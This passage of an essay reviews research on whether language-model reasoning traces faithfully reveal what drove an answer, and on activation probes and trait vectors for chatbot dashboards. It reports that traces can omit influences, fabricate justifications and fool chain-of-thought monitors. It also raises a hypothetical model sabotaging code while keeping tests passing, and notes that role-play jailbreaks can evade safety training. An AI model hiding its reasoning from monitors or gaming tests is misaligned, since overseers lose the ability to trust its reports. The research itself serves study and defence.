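This result depends on a lenient definition, under which a trace passed if it either acknowledged the clue or contained the steps. METR gives an invented example in which the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and the model claims to have dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. The trace passes because it contains the arithmetic, even though the dream is made up. When METR checked only whether the trace mentioned using the clue, the models often failed, even on complex clues. METR's evidence therefore supports a safety team's use of traces to detect what a model is doing more strongly than it supports showing them to users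 as an honest account of where an answer came from.

METR's argument applies best to hard tasks because these involve intermediate results. A model that plans to sabotage a piece of software has to work out where to make the change and how to keep the tests passing. It can do only a limited amount of work per token, so it benefits from writing these steps down, where a reader can find them. A simple bias involves no intermediate results, so it can affect a decision without appearing in the trace. For example, a model might slightly favor job candidates with a certain kind of name. METR accepted this limitation and named résumé screening and sycophancy as cases where the trace may reveal nothing.

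OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports a similar pattern from 13 evaluations. Traces revealed far more than actions and answers alone, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor, but monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that METR's conclusion is too optimistic even for influences that take some reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added a passing remark that favored one option. A monitor, itself a language model, read the reasoning traces and was told which remark to look for. It detected the influence in 12% of the cases where the remark had changed the choice. The researchers then split the remark into a chain of facts. For example, one original remark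 said that an airline's parent company had underpaid its staff. In the split version, the model had to connect the airline to a partner company, the partner to a contractor, and the contractor to a fine for withholding overtime pay. Detection rose only to 51%.

The monitor had only summaries of the Claude models' traces, so for those models some of the missing mentions may have been in the full text. Claude users would also see only summaries. The study also found that, in the same set of choices, instructions a developer might add to reduce off-topic bias lowered detection from 16% to 5%, while the remarks continued to influence the models.

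In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied medical diagnosis. In one task, a model read up to 22 facts about a patient and chose among ten thyroid conditions. The researchers focused on patients for whom the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without written reasoning. They then removed one fact, such as the patient's sex, and sampled many new responses to see how often the model still got the diagnosis right.

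Suppose the model is right in 50 of 100 attempts when the record includes the patient's sex, and in 40 of 100 when it does not. Including the patient's sex then accounts for at least 10 of the 50 correct diagnoses, or 20%. In general, if the model is right at a rate *p* with a fact and *q* without it, the fact accounts for at least (*p* − *q*)/*p* of the correct answers. If every important influence appears in the traces, at least that share of the traces for correct answers should include the fact as a reason.

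The minimum share for the patient's sex was 19% on average, yet sex was almost never used in the reasoning in the traces. The same was true of another item in the patient's record, with a minimum of 24%. A doctor might well consider a patient's sex when diagnosing thyroid disease, so the influence was not necessarily a mistake. But a doctor reading the trace to check the diagnosis would not have known that the patient's sex had influenced it.

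These results are compatible with METR's if the model needs the trace to reach a diagnosis but not to take the patient's sex into account. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable only when the influence itself takes several consecutive steps of reasoning, as METR's riddles probably did. The largest model they tested had 31 billion weights, which is small for a reasoning model in late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to the models behind the main chatbots.

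### Influences that nobody planted

The hint test gives strong evidence that traces can leave out something that changed the answer, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens in ordinary use. A supposed answer key in the middle of an exam question is easy to notice and odd enough to comment on. A real conversation contains dozens of details that could influence the answer, and most of them look harmless. Traces could therefore omit planted hints more or less often than they omit the influences in real conversations.

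*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use by searching for influences automatically. A language model read a sample of job, loan and university applications and suggested features that might affect the decision. Software then produced two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite, and compared seven models' decisions on the two versions. It reported a feature if the decisions differed by more than chance would explain and if, among the responses in which the decision changed, no more than 30% gave the feature as a reason.

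Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated debt as decisive in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A loan officer who read only one of those two traces would have seen an ordinary argument about debt. Of the responses in which the decision changed, only 12.4% cited religion.

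The search also found influences that earlier researchers had not tested, such as the formality of the writing in a loan application. Most of the effects were small, and the models did give many other features as reasons. The method can find only influences that the language model suggests, so the traces may be incomplete even when the search finds nothing unmentioned.

Neither kind of test can settle whether one particular trace is complete. In the thyroid example, the patient's sex accounts for at least 10 of the 50 correct diagnoses, but the experiment doesn't show which ones. So a dashboard could report how often a model's traces leave things out in tests, but it could not use that figure to certify that the trace on the screen is complete. The user with the restaurant question could learn more by asking it several times with the words "my friend's" and several times without them. If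 the advice is consistently less encouraging without those words, they probably mattered, whether or not the trace mentions them.

Leaving out a hint also doesn't make the rest of a trace false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. They generated 128 traces per question from three small models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance for hints in metadata or visual marks.

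Their distinction is fair and is a reason not to dismiss traces altogether. It helps users less, because a chatbot normally shows them one trace rather than 16, and that trace may leave out what changed the answer. The hint test also cannot show whether the steps in the trace contributed to the answer. Researchers have to alter the steps to find that out.

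## Do the written steps produce the answer, and can readers tell which ones matter?

Some written steps change the answer, but many have no measurable effect, and neither people nor AI models are good at telling them apart by reading. Researchers find out which steps matter by restarting the model partway through its reasoning trace, cutting the trace short, or altering a step, then checking whether the answer changes.

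### How a restart test works

To test a step, the researcher cuts a finished trace just before it and has the model write the rest again many times. The new endings differ because the model picks each word partly by chance. The researcher then cuts the trace just after the step and does the same. If the model reaches its original answer much more often with the step included, the step made that answer more likely.

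Suppose the trace about the restaurant contains the line "The user seems set on this, so I should be encouraging." Encouraging advice results from 20 of 50 restarts just before that line and 45 of 50 restarts just after it. The line has raised the probability of encouraging advice from 0.4 to 0.9.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, call this difference the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. The advantage is *Q* − *V*, where *V* is the probability of reaching the original answer from just before the step and *Q* is the probability from just after it. For the line above, it is 0.5. A negative advantage means the step made the original answer less likely. Researchers can also count how often the model reaches the correct answer, rather than the original one, to see whether a step helped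 it get the problem right.

The main example is a competition geometry problem. At one point the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and later "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Both read like routine self-checks. The first did not change the probability of reaching the correct final answer. The second led the model to find a sign error in the position of one point and raised that probability from about 0.52 to about 0.94.

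The model may still need a step that has an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues describe a model working through a logical expression that it always gets right. It may have to evaluate every part, but it does so reliably after any restart, so no single step changes the probability of a correct answer. The test finds steps that changed this probability while the outcome was still uncertain, but it can miss routine work that the answer depends on.

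### How rare the turning points are

Du and colleagues tested three small open-weight Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, on 180 math problems. They took 30 problems from each of six collections, which range from school word problems to competition questions. Each model wrote ten responses per problem, and the researchers ran 50 restarts at every step. All three models ran with their thinking mode off, though they still wrote out steps. The researchers also tested the smallest model with thinking on, using three of the six collections.

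The researchers called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than 0.1. Fifty restarts are too few to reliably detect a change that small at a single step. When the probability is near one half, they reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more. The researchers therefore looked for points where the probability moved to a new level and stayed there, which let them pool the restarts from neighboring steps. To check this method, they split the restarts in half. Of the steps they identified with one half, 97–99% passed again with the other, compared with only 10–36% when they tested single steps without pooling. The pooled method is weaker when the probability climbs gradually, because it may attribute to one step a change that built up over several.

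About 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential with thinking off, and about 0.5% with thinking on, which is one or two steps in a trace of 300. With thinking off, responses to the hardest competition problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while responses to easier problems did so less often.

With thinking turned on, 61% of responses were likely to be right from the first step onwards, up from 24% with it off. Du and colleagues conclude that more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". The test does not support so strong a conclusion, because restarting from the first step lets the model write a whole new trace. A high probability at that point means the model will reliably reach the answer, but it may still need the reasoning to get there.

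The researchers also ran restarts on 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of the model's responses contained a consequential step. When the question included an expert's supposed opinion, only 15% did, and the model nearly always agreed with the expert. The hint had usually determined the answer before the model wrote anything. A dashboard that highlighted consequential steps would have highlighted nothing in most of those responses, even though the hint had clearly influenced the answer.

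### Can readers pick out the steps that matter?

Measuring advantage takes a lot of computing, so a designer might prefer to have a second model read the trace and mark the important steps. Du and colleagues tried this with four Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters. Each model received the problem, the correct answer and the full response, and rated how much a given step had changed the probability of the final answer. The best model did better than chance, but on the main test set it scored about one-ninth as high as the researchers did by using half of the restarts to predict the results of the other half.

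Training the models on restart results helped, but unevenly. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55–60% were consequential for the stronger models in responses that ended in a wrong answer, but only 8–16% were in responses that ended in a right answer. Du and colleagues suspect that wrong responses are easier partly because the model often jumps to a wrong answer at the very end. A user would not know whether the answer was right, and could not give the highlighting model the correct answer either.

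People have trouble with a related task. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested 80 adults with university degrees on 50 excerpts from traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, all about simple math problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones. Participants had to choose which of the four, if removed, would make the model write something different in place of the target. They were also shown how the replacement would begin.

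Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody reached 50%, and neither a scientific background nor familiarity with reasoning traces made a significant difference. Taking more time did not help either. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was correct only 42% of the time according to the abstract, or 40% according to the results section.

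One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead started to write about what it should find first. A reader might well choose the earlier sentence that restates the problem, since it contains the number 60.

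Levy and colleagues measured whether removing a sentence changed a later sentence, not whether it changed the answer. Removing a filler phrase, as in this example, may only change the order in which the model mentions things. The study is good evidence that people misjudge how one part of a trace leads to another, but it doesn't show that they would miss a step that changed the result. In the other study, trained models rather than people did a task closer to spotting such a step. Readability also seems to vary between models, since participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's.

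### Writing on after the answer has settled

A restart lets the model reason again, so it can't show whether the model could already have answered. To test this, researchers cut the trace short and make the model answer immediately. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions. They also trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations, and had another model read the partial trace and report which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

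On general-knowledge questions, the forced answers and the probe often matched the final answer near the start of the trace, long before the reader could find it in the text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because the model keeps writing as if it were still deciding. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had assigned more than 90% probability to one option from the beginning.

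On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, all three methods started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved at about the same pace, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. For gpt-oss-120b, the methods still improved at different rates, but the gap was about half as large as on the easier questions.

DeepSeek-R1 made remarks that reconsidered or backtracked more than twice as often per step in traces where the probe was less confident as in traces where it was highly confident throughout, so these remarks were not merely performative. But the researchers found no consistent link between when the remarks appeared and when the probe's confidence changed. Highlighting every "wait" on a dashboard would therefore not reliably show users where those changes happened.

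In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence in traces from three other open-weight models. The model's confidence typically jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The timing depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the task, which seems to contradict the results for DeepSeek-R1.

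Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. Scalena and colleagues left out traces where the model could answer correctly without any reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found the most performative writing on easy questions of that kind, so removing them would make difficulty look less important.

Text after the jump can still affect the answer. Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. When they changed half, the figures were 72% and 27%. So the model could have stopped early and given the same answer, but enough errors in the later text could still change that answer. The researchers also warn that later steps may have uses their test can't detect, such as helping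 with follow-up questions.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. In nearly all the models it tested, the probability of the final answer rose as the model received more of its own trace, and the paper concludes that the models were using their reasoning. The two findings are compatible because this probability was averaged over many questions. The average can keep rising even if the answer settles early in some traces, as long as it settles late in others.

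### Why studies disagree about difficulty and training

Researchers call a step load-bearing if the answer depends on it and decorative if it has little or no effect on the answer. The number of steps in each group depends partly on how researchers test them.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in a step and measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, because an intact earlier step can hide the importance of a later one that repeats it. A step's score is the average size of the two changes in confidence. If altering a step lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.90 in the first case and from 0.60 to 0.25 in the second, the score is the average of 0.05 and 0.35, or 0.20.

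On a collection of competition-style math problems, more than 30% of the steps by Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of the steps by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Some of the decorative steps were self-checks. A third model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed, which supports the claim that those steps had little effect on its answers.

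These figures can be consistent with the finding that about 98% of steps are not consequential, because the two studies used different tests. Du and colleagues required a change of more than 0.1 and let the model reason again after each restart, while Zhao and colleagues made it answer immediately. A step that moves the probability by 0.03 is too small to be consequential by Du and colleagues' standard, but it is not decorative by Zhao and colleagues' standard.

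The effect of difficulty is clearest when researchers insert an error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step of a correct solution, removed everything after it and made the model continue. On easy school word problems, changing a number or an operation led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases, and the model mostly continued as if the error were not there. On hard arithmetic, changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases. A second model showed the same pattern, although both were small and neither was built for long reasoning.

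*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) reports what looks like the reverse. The models followed chains of two to six made-up facts, writing down each intermediate result. The researchers replaced the activations at one of these results with activations from a run where the result was different. They counted the step as load-bearing only if the final answer changed to the one the new result implied. For Qwen3-4B, about 77% of steps were load-bearing, regardless of chain length. For the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68% with two facts to 30% with six.

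This test is stricter than Jia and Mu's, which counted any wrong answer, including one caused by general confusion. Strictness can't fully explain the difference, because when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the text instead of the activations, the weaker model's rate was higher but still fell as the chains grew longer. A long chain of simple lookups may be a different kind of difficulty from hard arithmetic. The method also matters, since on identical items text editing gave 88% for Qwen3-4B and replacing activations gave 77%.

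The evidence that training affects whether the steps matter is weaker. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On school math, 91% of deletions changed the answer for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but only 4% did for DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But when Jia and Mu corrupted steps in the reasoning of a smaller version of R1 on similar problems, only 5% of its answers became wrong.

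These results could be compatible because Jia and Mu let the model continue reasoning, so a model trained to check its work could depend on its steps and still repair a bad one. There are also reasons to doubt the high figures. When OpenAI's o4-mini had to label film reviews as positive or negative using only one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer 1.6% of the time, while random guessing would match it about 50% of the time. Many of the altered prompts may therefore have produced no usable answer, which would also inflate the share of sentences that seem necessary. Basu and Chakraborty could test only o4-mini's visible text, not its hidden trace, and they classified one of Grok-4's modes as lacking this training because of how it behaved. Training may well matter, but we can't tell how much from this study.

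### What highlighting the key steps would cost

A dashboard that highlights key steps needs to measure their effect, because neither the wording nor a second model's opinion identifies them reliably. The most direct way is to restart the model many times at each step. The small Qwen3 model's traces on hard competition problems had a median of about 300 steps, so 50 restarts per step would mean 15,000 restarts for one trace. If each restart is as long as the rest of the original trace, the average restart is half a trace long, and the model would write the equivalent of 7,500 full traces. If the original trace cost one cent, the highlighting would cost about $75.

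Even that figure assumes that the designer pools neighboring steps. Du and colleagues estimate that detecting a change of 0.1 at a single step without pooling would take about 392 restarts at each point. By the same calculation, that would cost almost $590. A designer could save money by testing every tenth step first and looking closely only where the probability moved, but could miss changes that cancel out in between.

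Forcing immediate answers is much cheaper, because the model writes only a few words each time, although it still has to process the trace up to that point:

| Method | Runs for a 300-step trace | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 restarts per step | 15,000 continuations | Steps that changed where the model was heading |
| Forced answer after each step | 301 short answers | Where the answer settled |
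| Altered numbers, with earlier steps intact and altered | Up to 1,200 short answers | Steps whose numbers affected the answer |

Scalena and colleagues say that even the second method takes too much computation for routine use, and they trained probes to estimate the same point from activations in a single pass. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) proposes another substitute, which is to change selected model parameters and measure the effect on the model's confidence in the answer. Both require access to the model's internals, and a designer would have to check them against a more direct test before relying on them.

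A developer who receives only a summary from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can't restart the model from the middle of a trace. The companies could run this restart test themselves, and so could anyone with an open-weight model and enough computing power.

Advice is harder to test than math because it has no single final answer to match. For the restaurant question, another model would have to sort thousands of new responses into encouraging and discouraging ones, and its mistakes would add uncertainty. If the line about being encouraging still stood out, the dashboard could truthfully label it "After this step, the advice was much more likely to be encouraging." The label "Main reason for this advice" would go beyond what the test measured, since a restart shows that a step changed the outcome but not that the model used the step's words as a human reader would.

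## Can a dashboard read the model's internal state?

A dashboard can read some properties of a model's internal state if its designers have access to the model's activations. These readings don't depend on what the model writes, so they might reveal an influence that is missing from the reasoning trace. But the main prototypes use small open-weight models, and their designers checked the readings mostly on artificial text.

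The first working prototype, TalkTuner, reads the user model, while the later panel by Karny and colleagues reads traits of the chatbot itself.

### How TalkTuner reads the user model

Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, to display the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To train probes for these attributes, they needed conversations in which the user's attributes were known. They could not find a suitable collection of real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations, with instructions that specified an attribute of the user, such as being male or over 65.

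GPT-4 then read the conversations and guessed the attributes. Its guesses matched the assigned labels in 88% of conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It could not reliably tell a user's education unless the user mentioned it. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations and the resulting probes confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

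At the end of each conversation, the researchers added the start of a sentence by the chatbot, such as "I think the age of this user is". They recorded the 5,120 activations in each layer at the last token of this sentence, where the model would be about to name the attribute. They then trained a separate probe for each category, such as "adolescent", to distinguish it from the other categories of the same attribute. Each probe computes

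*p* = σ(*x* · θ)

Here *x* is the list of activations and θ is the list of weights the probe learned in training. The dot means the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. With only three activations, (1, 2, −1), and weights (0.5, 1, 0.5), the sum would be 0.5 + 2 − 0.5 = 2, and *p* would be about 0.88.

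The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. In the best layer, accuracy ranged from 94% (for gender) to 98% (for age). Asking the chatbot worked much less well. It declined to guess the user's gender in 88% of conversations. In one example, the middle layers already contained the right answer, but the last two layers replaced it with a refusal. This supports Viégas and Wattenberg's suggestion that a dashboard could show information that a chatbot will not give when asked.

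The test conversations came from the same two models as the training conversations, which probably made the task easier. A language model writing a recognizably male user may rely on stereotypes that many real men don't fit. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the gender probe on comments by 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for men and for women, was 85%. In their small user study, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns.

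These figures compare a probe's readings with users' real attributes, so they only indirectly measure how well a dashboard shows the model's internal state. If the chatbot's activations represent a male user as female, a gauge that shows "female" reads the model correctly even though the user is male. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a bad probe from a good probe on a model that represents the user incorrectly. It also can't show whether the information affects the model's answers.

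### Changing the user model to see if the answer changes

To test whether the user model affects answers, Chen and colleagues altered the activations while the chatbot was responding. A probe's weights form a direction in activation space, so adding a multiple of them pushes the activations towards a category such as "older adult". The researchers wrote 30 questions for each attribute, including one about how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, for example one with the activations pushed towards male and one towards female. GPT-4 then matched each answer to a kind of user. Guessing would be right half the time.

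They did this with two sets of probes. They trained the reading probes on the added sentence about the user. The control probes used the same conversations but were trained on activations at the end of the user's last message, where the model is about to respond to the request.

| Attribute | Reading probes: accuracy | Control probes: accuracy | Reading probes: answer changed as expected | Control probes: answer changed as expected |
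|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The reading probes were slightly better at identifying the user's attributes, but the control probes were better at changing the answers. Of the 120 questions, the control probes succeeded on about 117 and the reading probes on about 105.

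Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the control probes were trained on activations the model computes while preparing to handle many different requests. The reading probes were trained on activations from when the model was only about to name an attribute. Those activations may record the user's age very clearly, but in a form the model doesn't use when it recommends a hobby, so changing them may not change the recommendation.

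Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) offers a related explanation, based on preliminary work. How a feature (a pattern researchers have identified in the model's activations) connects to later parts of the network predicts whether changing it will change the model's behavior. A feature with weak connections to those parts could be easy to read and still have little effect on behavior.

In one test, a user in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. The chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it falsely answered that there were no direct flights. A user who saw only that answer would have no reason to connect it with their presumed income. A gauge showing "low socioeconomic status" could at least prompt them to check.

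The causal test is the best evidence that TalkTuner's readings relate to the chatbot's behavior, but it doesn't show how much they matter in an ordinary conversation. The researchers chose questions whose answers might depend on the attribute, and they made large changes to the activations in ten layers at once. They also assumed that the model represents the four attributes independently. If shifting its representation of socioeconomic status also shifted its representation of education, income alone may not explain the change in the Hawaii answer.

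### How to build a trait vector

A trait vector needs less data than a set of probes. In a 2026 study, Karny and colleagues built one vector for each of six traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another open-weight model from Meta. They used pairs of contrasting system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. For empathy, they told the model in one prompt to respond with deep understanding, and in the other to stick to facts and dismiss the user's feelings.

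For each trait, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five such pairs and 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has just lost their job. Llama answered every question under every prompt, which gave 400 responses per trait. Another model removed responses that did not show the intended behavior. The researchers averaged the activations within each remaining response, then averaged the results separately for the empathetic and unempathetic responses. The trait vector is the empathetic average minus the unempathetic average.

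Toxicity and sycophancy were harder because Llama refused some of the requests for such responses, and the model that judged its responses misclassified some of them. The researchers had to generate five times as many responses and use a stronger judge.

To score a conversation, the software takes the activations *a* at the last token of the user's message and compares them with the trait vector *v*:

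*s* = (*a* · *v*) / |*v*|²

Suppose there are only two activations, with *a* = (3, 1) and *v* = (4, 2). Then *a* · *v* = 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14, and |*v*|², the squared length of *v*, is 4² + 2² = 20. The score is 14/20 = 0.7, so the part of *a* that points along *v* is 0.7 times as long as *v*. In 2025, Karny and colleagues divided by |*v*| instead, which gives about 3.13 for the same numbers. Raw scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

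Because the formula divides by |*v*|², the empathetic group average used to build the vector would score exactly 1 point higher than the unempathetic one. But the formula does not set zero at neutral behavior. The two averages could score 0.5 and −0.5, or 1.2 and 0.2. A score of 0.7 would be above the empathetic average in the first case, but exactly halfway between the two averages in the second. The panel nevertheless labels every positive score "empathetic" and every negative score "unempathetic".

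Raw scores for different traits also have different ranges, so the researchers rescaled them. They wrote system prompts to push each trait to its extremes and simulated 12-turn conversations in ten random orders. They divided positive scores by the highest score from these simulations and negative scores by the lowest. A raw score of 0.7 would appear as 50% for sycophancy if the highest sycophancy score were 1.4, but as 100% for toxicity if the highest toxicity score were 0.7.

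In the restaurant example, a sycophancy bar that is a third full would therefore mean that the score is a third of the highest score from the simulations, not that a third of the answer is flattery or that the advice has a one-in-three chance of being sycophantic. The software also takes the reading before the model writes its reply, so the bar is closer to a forecast of the reply than a record of it.

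### What the checks on trait scores measured

Karny and colleagues checked the scores against system prompts that asked for different amounts of a trait. For each trait, Claude wrote ten prompts at each level from 1 to 10. A level 3 empathy prompt, for example, asked for a fairly unempathetic assistant. For all six traits, a straight line relating prompt level to score accounted for at least 90% of the variation in scores (*R*² ≥ 0.90).

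The figure may be slightly inflated. The researchers took the activations from layer 11 because it gave the highest average *R*² in this same test, and half of the test questions came from the set they had used to build the vectors.

They also had three people, including one of the researchers, rate 60 of the system prompts from 1 to 10. The ratings differed from the intended levels by 0.99 points on average, with an *R*² of 0.88. This is good evidence that Claude's prompts asked for roughly the right amount of each trait, but the raters judged the instructions, not Llama's replies. Together, the two checks show that the scores closely follow the system prompt's instructions, but not that they follow the model's behavior.

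This matters most for sycophancy, because chatbots flatter people without being told to. In another test, closer to that situation, the researchers simulated conversations in which user messages were designed to bring out each trait, and measured how far the scores moved. With an ordinary assistant, messages designed to elicit empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, but those designed to elicit sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages did not make Llama more sycophantic or the score did not register the change, and someone would have to rate the replies to find out which. If the chatbot started to flatter the user who is excited about a friend's restaurant, the sycophancy bar might hardly move.

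The 2025 version, which used a smaller Llama model, was less reliable. *R*² ranged from 0.34 for hallucination (making things up) to 0.90, and was below 0.6 for sycophancy. Shorter system prompts also produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. A dashboard with that flaw could show a personality change when the developer had only shortened the prompt.

In one case from the 2026 user study, the empathy score disagreed with the text. A participant asked for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator. The replies read as supportive, and the participant gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy, but the empathy score was negative on every turn. Karny and colleagues treated the score as the reference and counted the participant's rating as a large error.

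They had reason to prefer activations, since a reply's wording can hide sycophancy. But their checks do not show that the score is right when it contradicts the text. The score may reflect something the participant missed, or the zero point for empathy may be in the wrong place. A dashboard could accurately report that the activations resembled those of a model instructed to be unempathetic, but it would need evidence from replies to state that "This reply is unempathetic."

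### How reliable are such directions in larger models?

Research on larger models gives stronger evidence that directions in activation space can affect behavior, but also more reasons to be careful about what a gauge displays.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, each play up to 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and pirate. For each model, they subtracted the average activations in these roles from those of its normal assistant persona. The model's position along the resulting direction measures how much it is behaving like its usual self. When the researchers stopped two of the models from moving too far from the assistant end of this direction, the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful responses to prompts that used role-play to get around safety training, and they did no worse overall on tests of ability.

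The same direction predicted harm only moderately well. Lu and colleagues took a reading on one turn and made a harmful request on the next. The reading's correlation with the rate of harmful responses was between 0.39 and 0.52, so it accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful responses. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful responses, so a reading there would be fairly reassuring. If the reading was far from that end, a user would know that the chatbot was out of character but not whether it was dangerous.

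Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found comparable directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model than those used in the dashboards. They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions from each average. Some of the resulting vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers removed patterns common in neutral text, though they expected some of this contamination to remain.

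In one check, the researchers wrote a message about taking Tylenol for back pain and changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous. The emotion readings changed with it, which suggests they responded to the meaning of the message and not just its wording. A dashboard designer could test a sycophancy gauge in a similar way, by keeping the tone of a reply the same and changing only whether it agrees with a user's false claim.

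Pushing Claude's activations along the emotion vectors changed which activities it said it preferred, so the vectors affect its behavior rather than merely correlating with it. But they tracked whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, not a lasting state of the assistant. A high reading for "desperate" might come from a user's message about an eviction notice, in which case the label "Claude is desperate" would be wrong even if the measurement was accurate. Sofroniew and colleagues also stress that their results do not imply that the model feels anything.

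A direction can also change its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers to yes/no questions from false ones. At the start of a conversation, the probe classed "no" as the more factual answer to whether the model has conscious experiences. After the researchers replayed a long conversation about the model's consciousness, the probe classed "yes" as more factual. The probe's readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

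An instruction to give false answers would not fully explain the reversal. The researchers had trained the probe on examples where the user declared an "opposite day", so that it would still identify the true answer when the model was told to give the false one. When they replayed an argument in which the model took both sides, the readings switched with the role it was playing. The readings barely changed after a clearly fictional story, so the topic alone was not enough to change them. Pushing the activations in a fixed direction could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so the result of a causal test at the start may not hold later.

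Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations and chose dramatic ones, so the study doesn't show how often readings reverse in everyday use. The effect was weaker in a version of Gemma with 12 billion weights and almost absent in one with 4 billion. Good results from a model with 8 billion weights, like the one Karny and colleagues used, may therefore make the method look more stable than it would be in a larger chatbot.

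Better training data can fix some of these problems. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests to misuse Google's models. Probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text can hide a short harmful passage. Using the strongest signals in the text instead of the average improved the results, but the probes also needed varied training data to work across different kinds of input. Attempts to trick the model into complying remained difficult to detect.

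Varied examples appear to help more than a larger number of similar ones. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) cites several studies in which probes stopped improving after a certain amount of data but still benefited from new kinds. TalkTuner's accuracy also leveled off, at about 300 to 500 conversations per category. It would probably gain less from another thousand conversations written by GPT-3.5 than from a smaller number from real users, especially long ones.

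### Why users of closed models cannot take these readings

The APIs for closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini return text but not activations, so users and outside developers can't apply probes or trait vectors to these models. Karny and colleagues ran an open-weight model on their own equipment for this reason.

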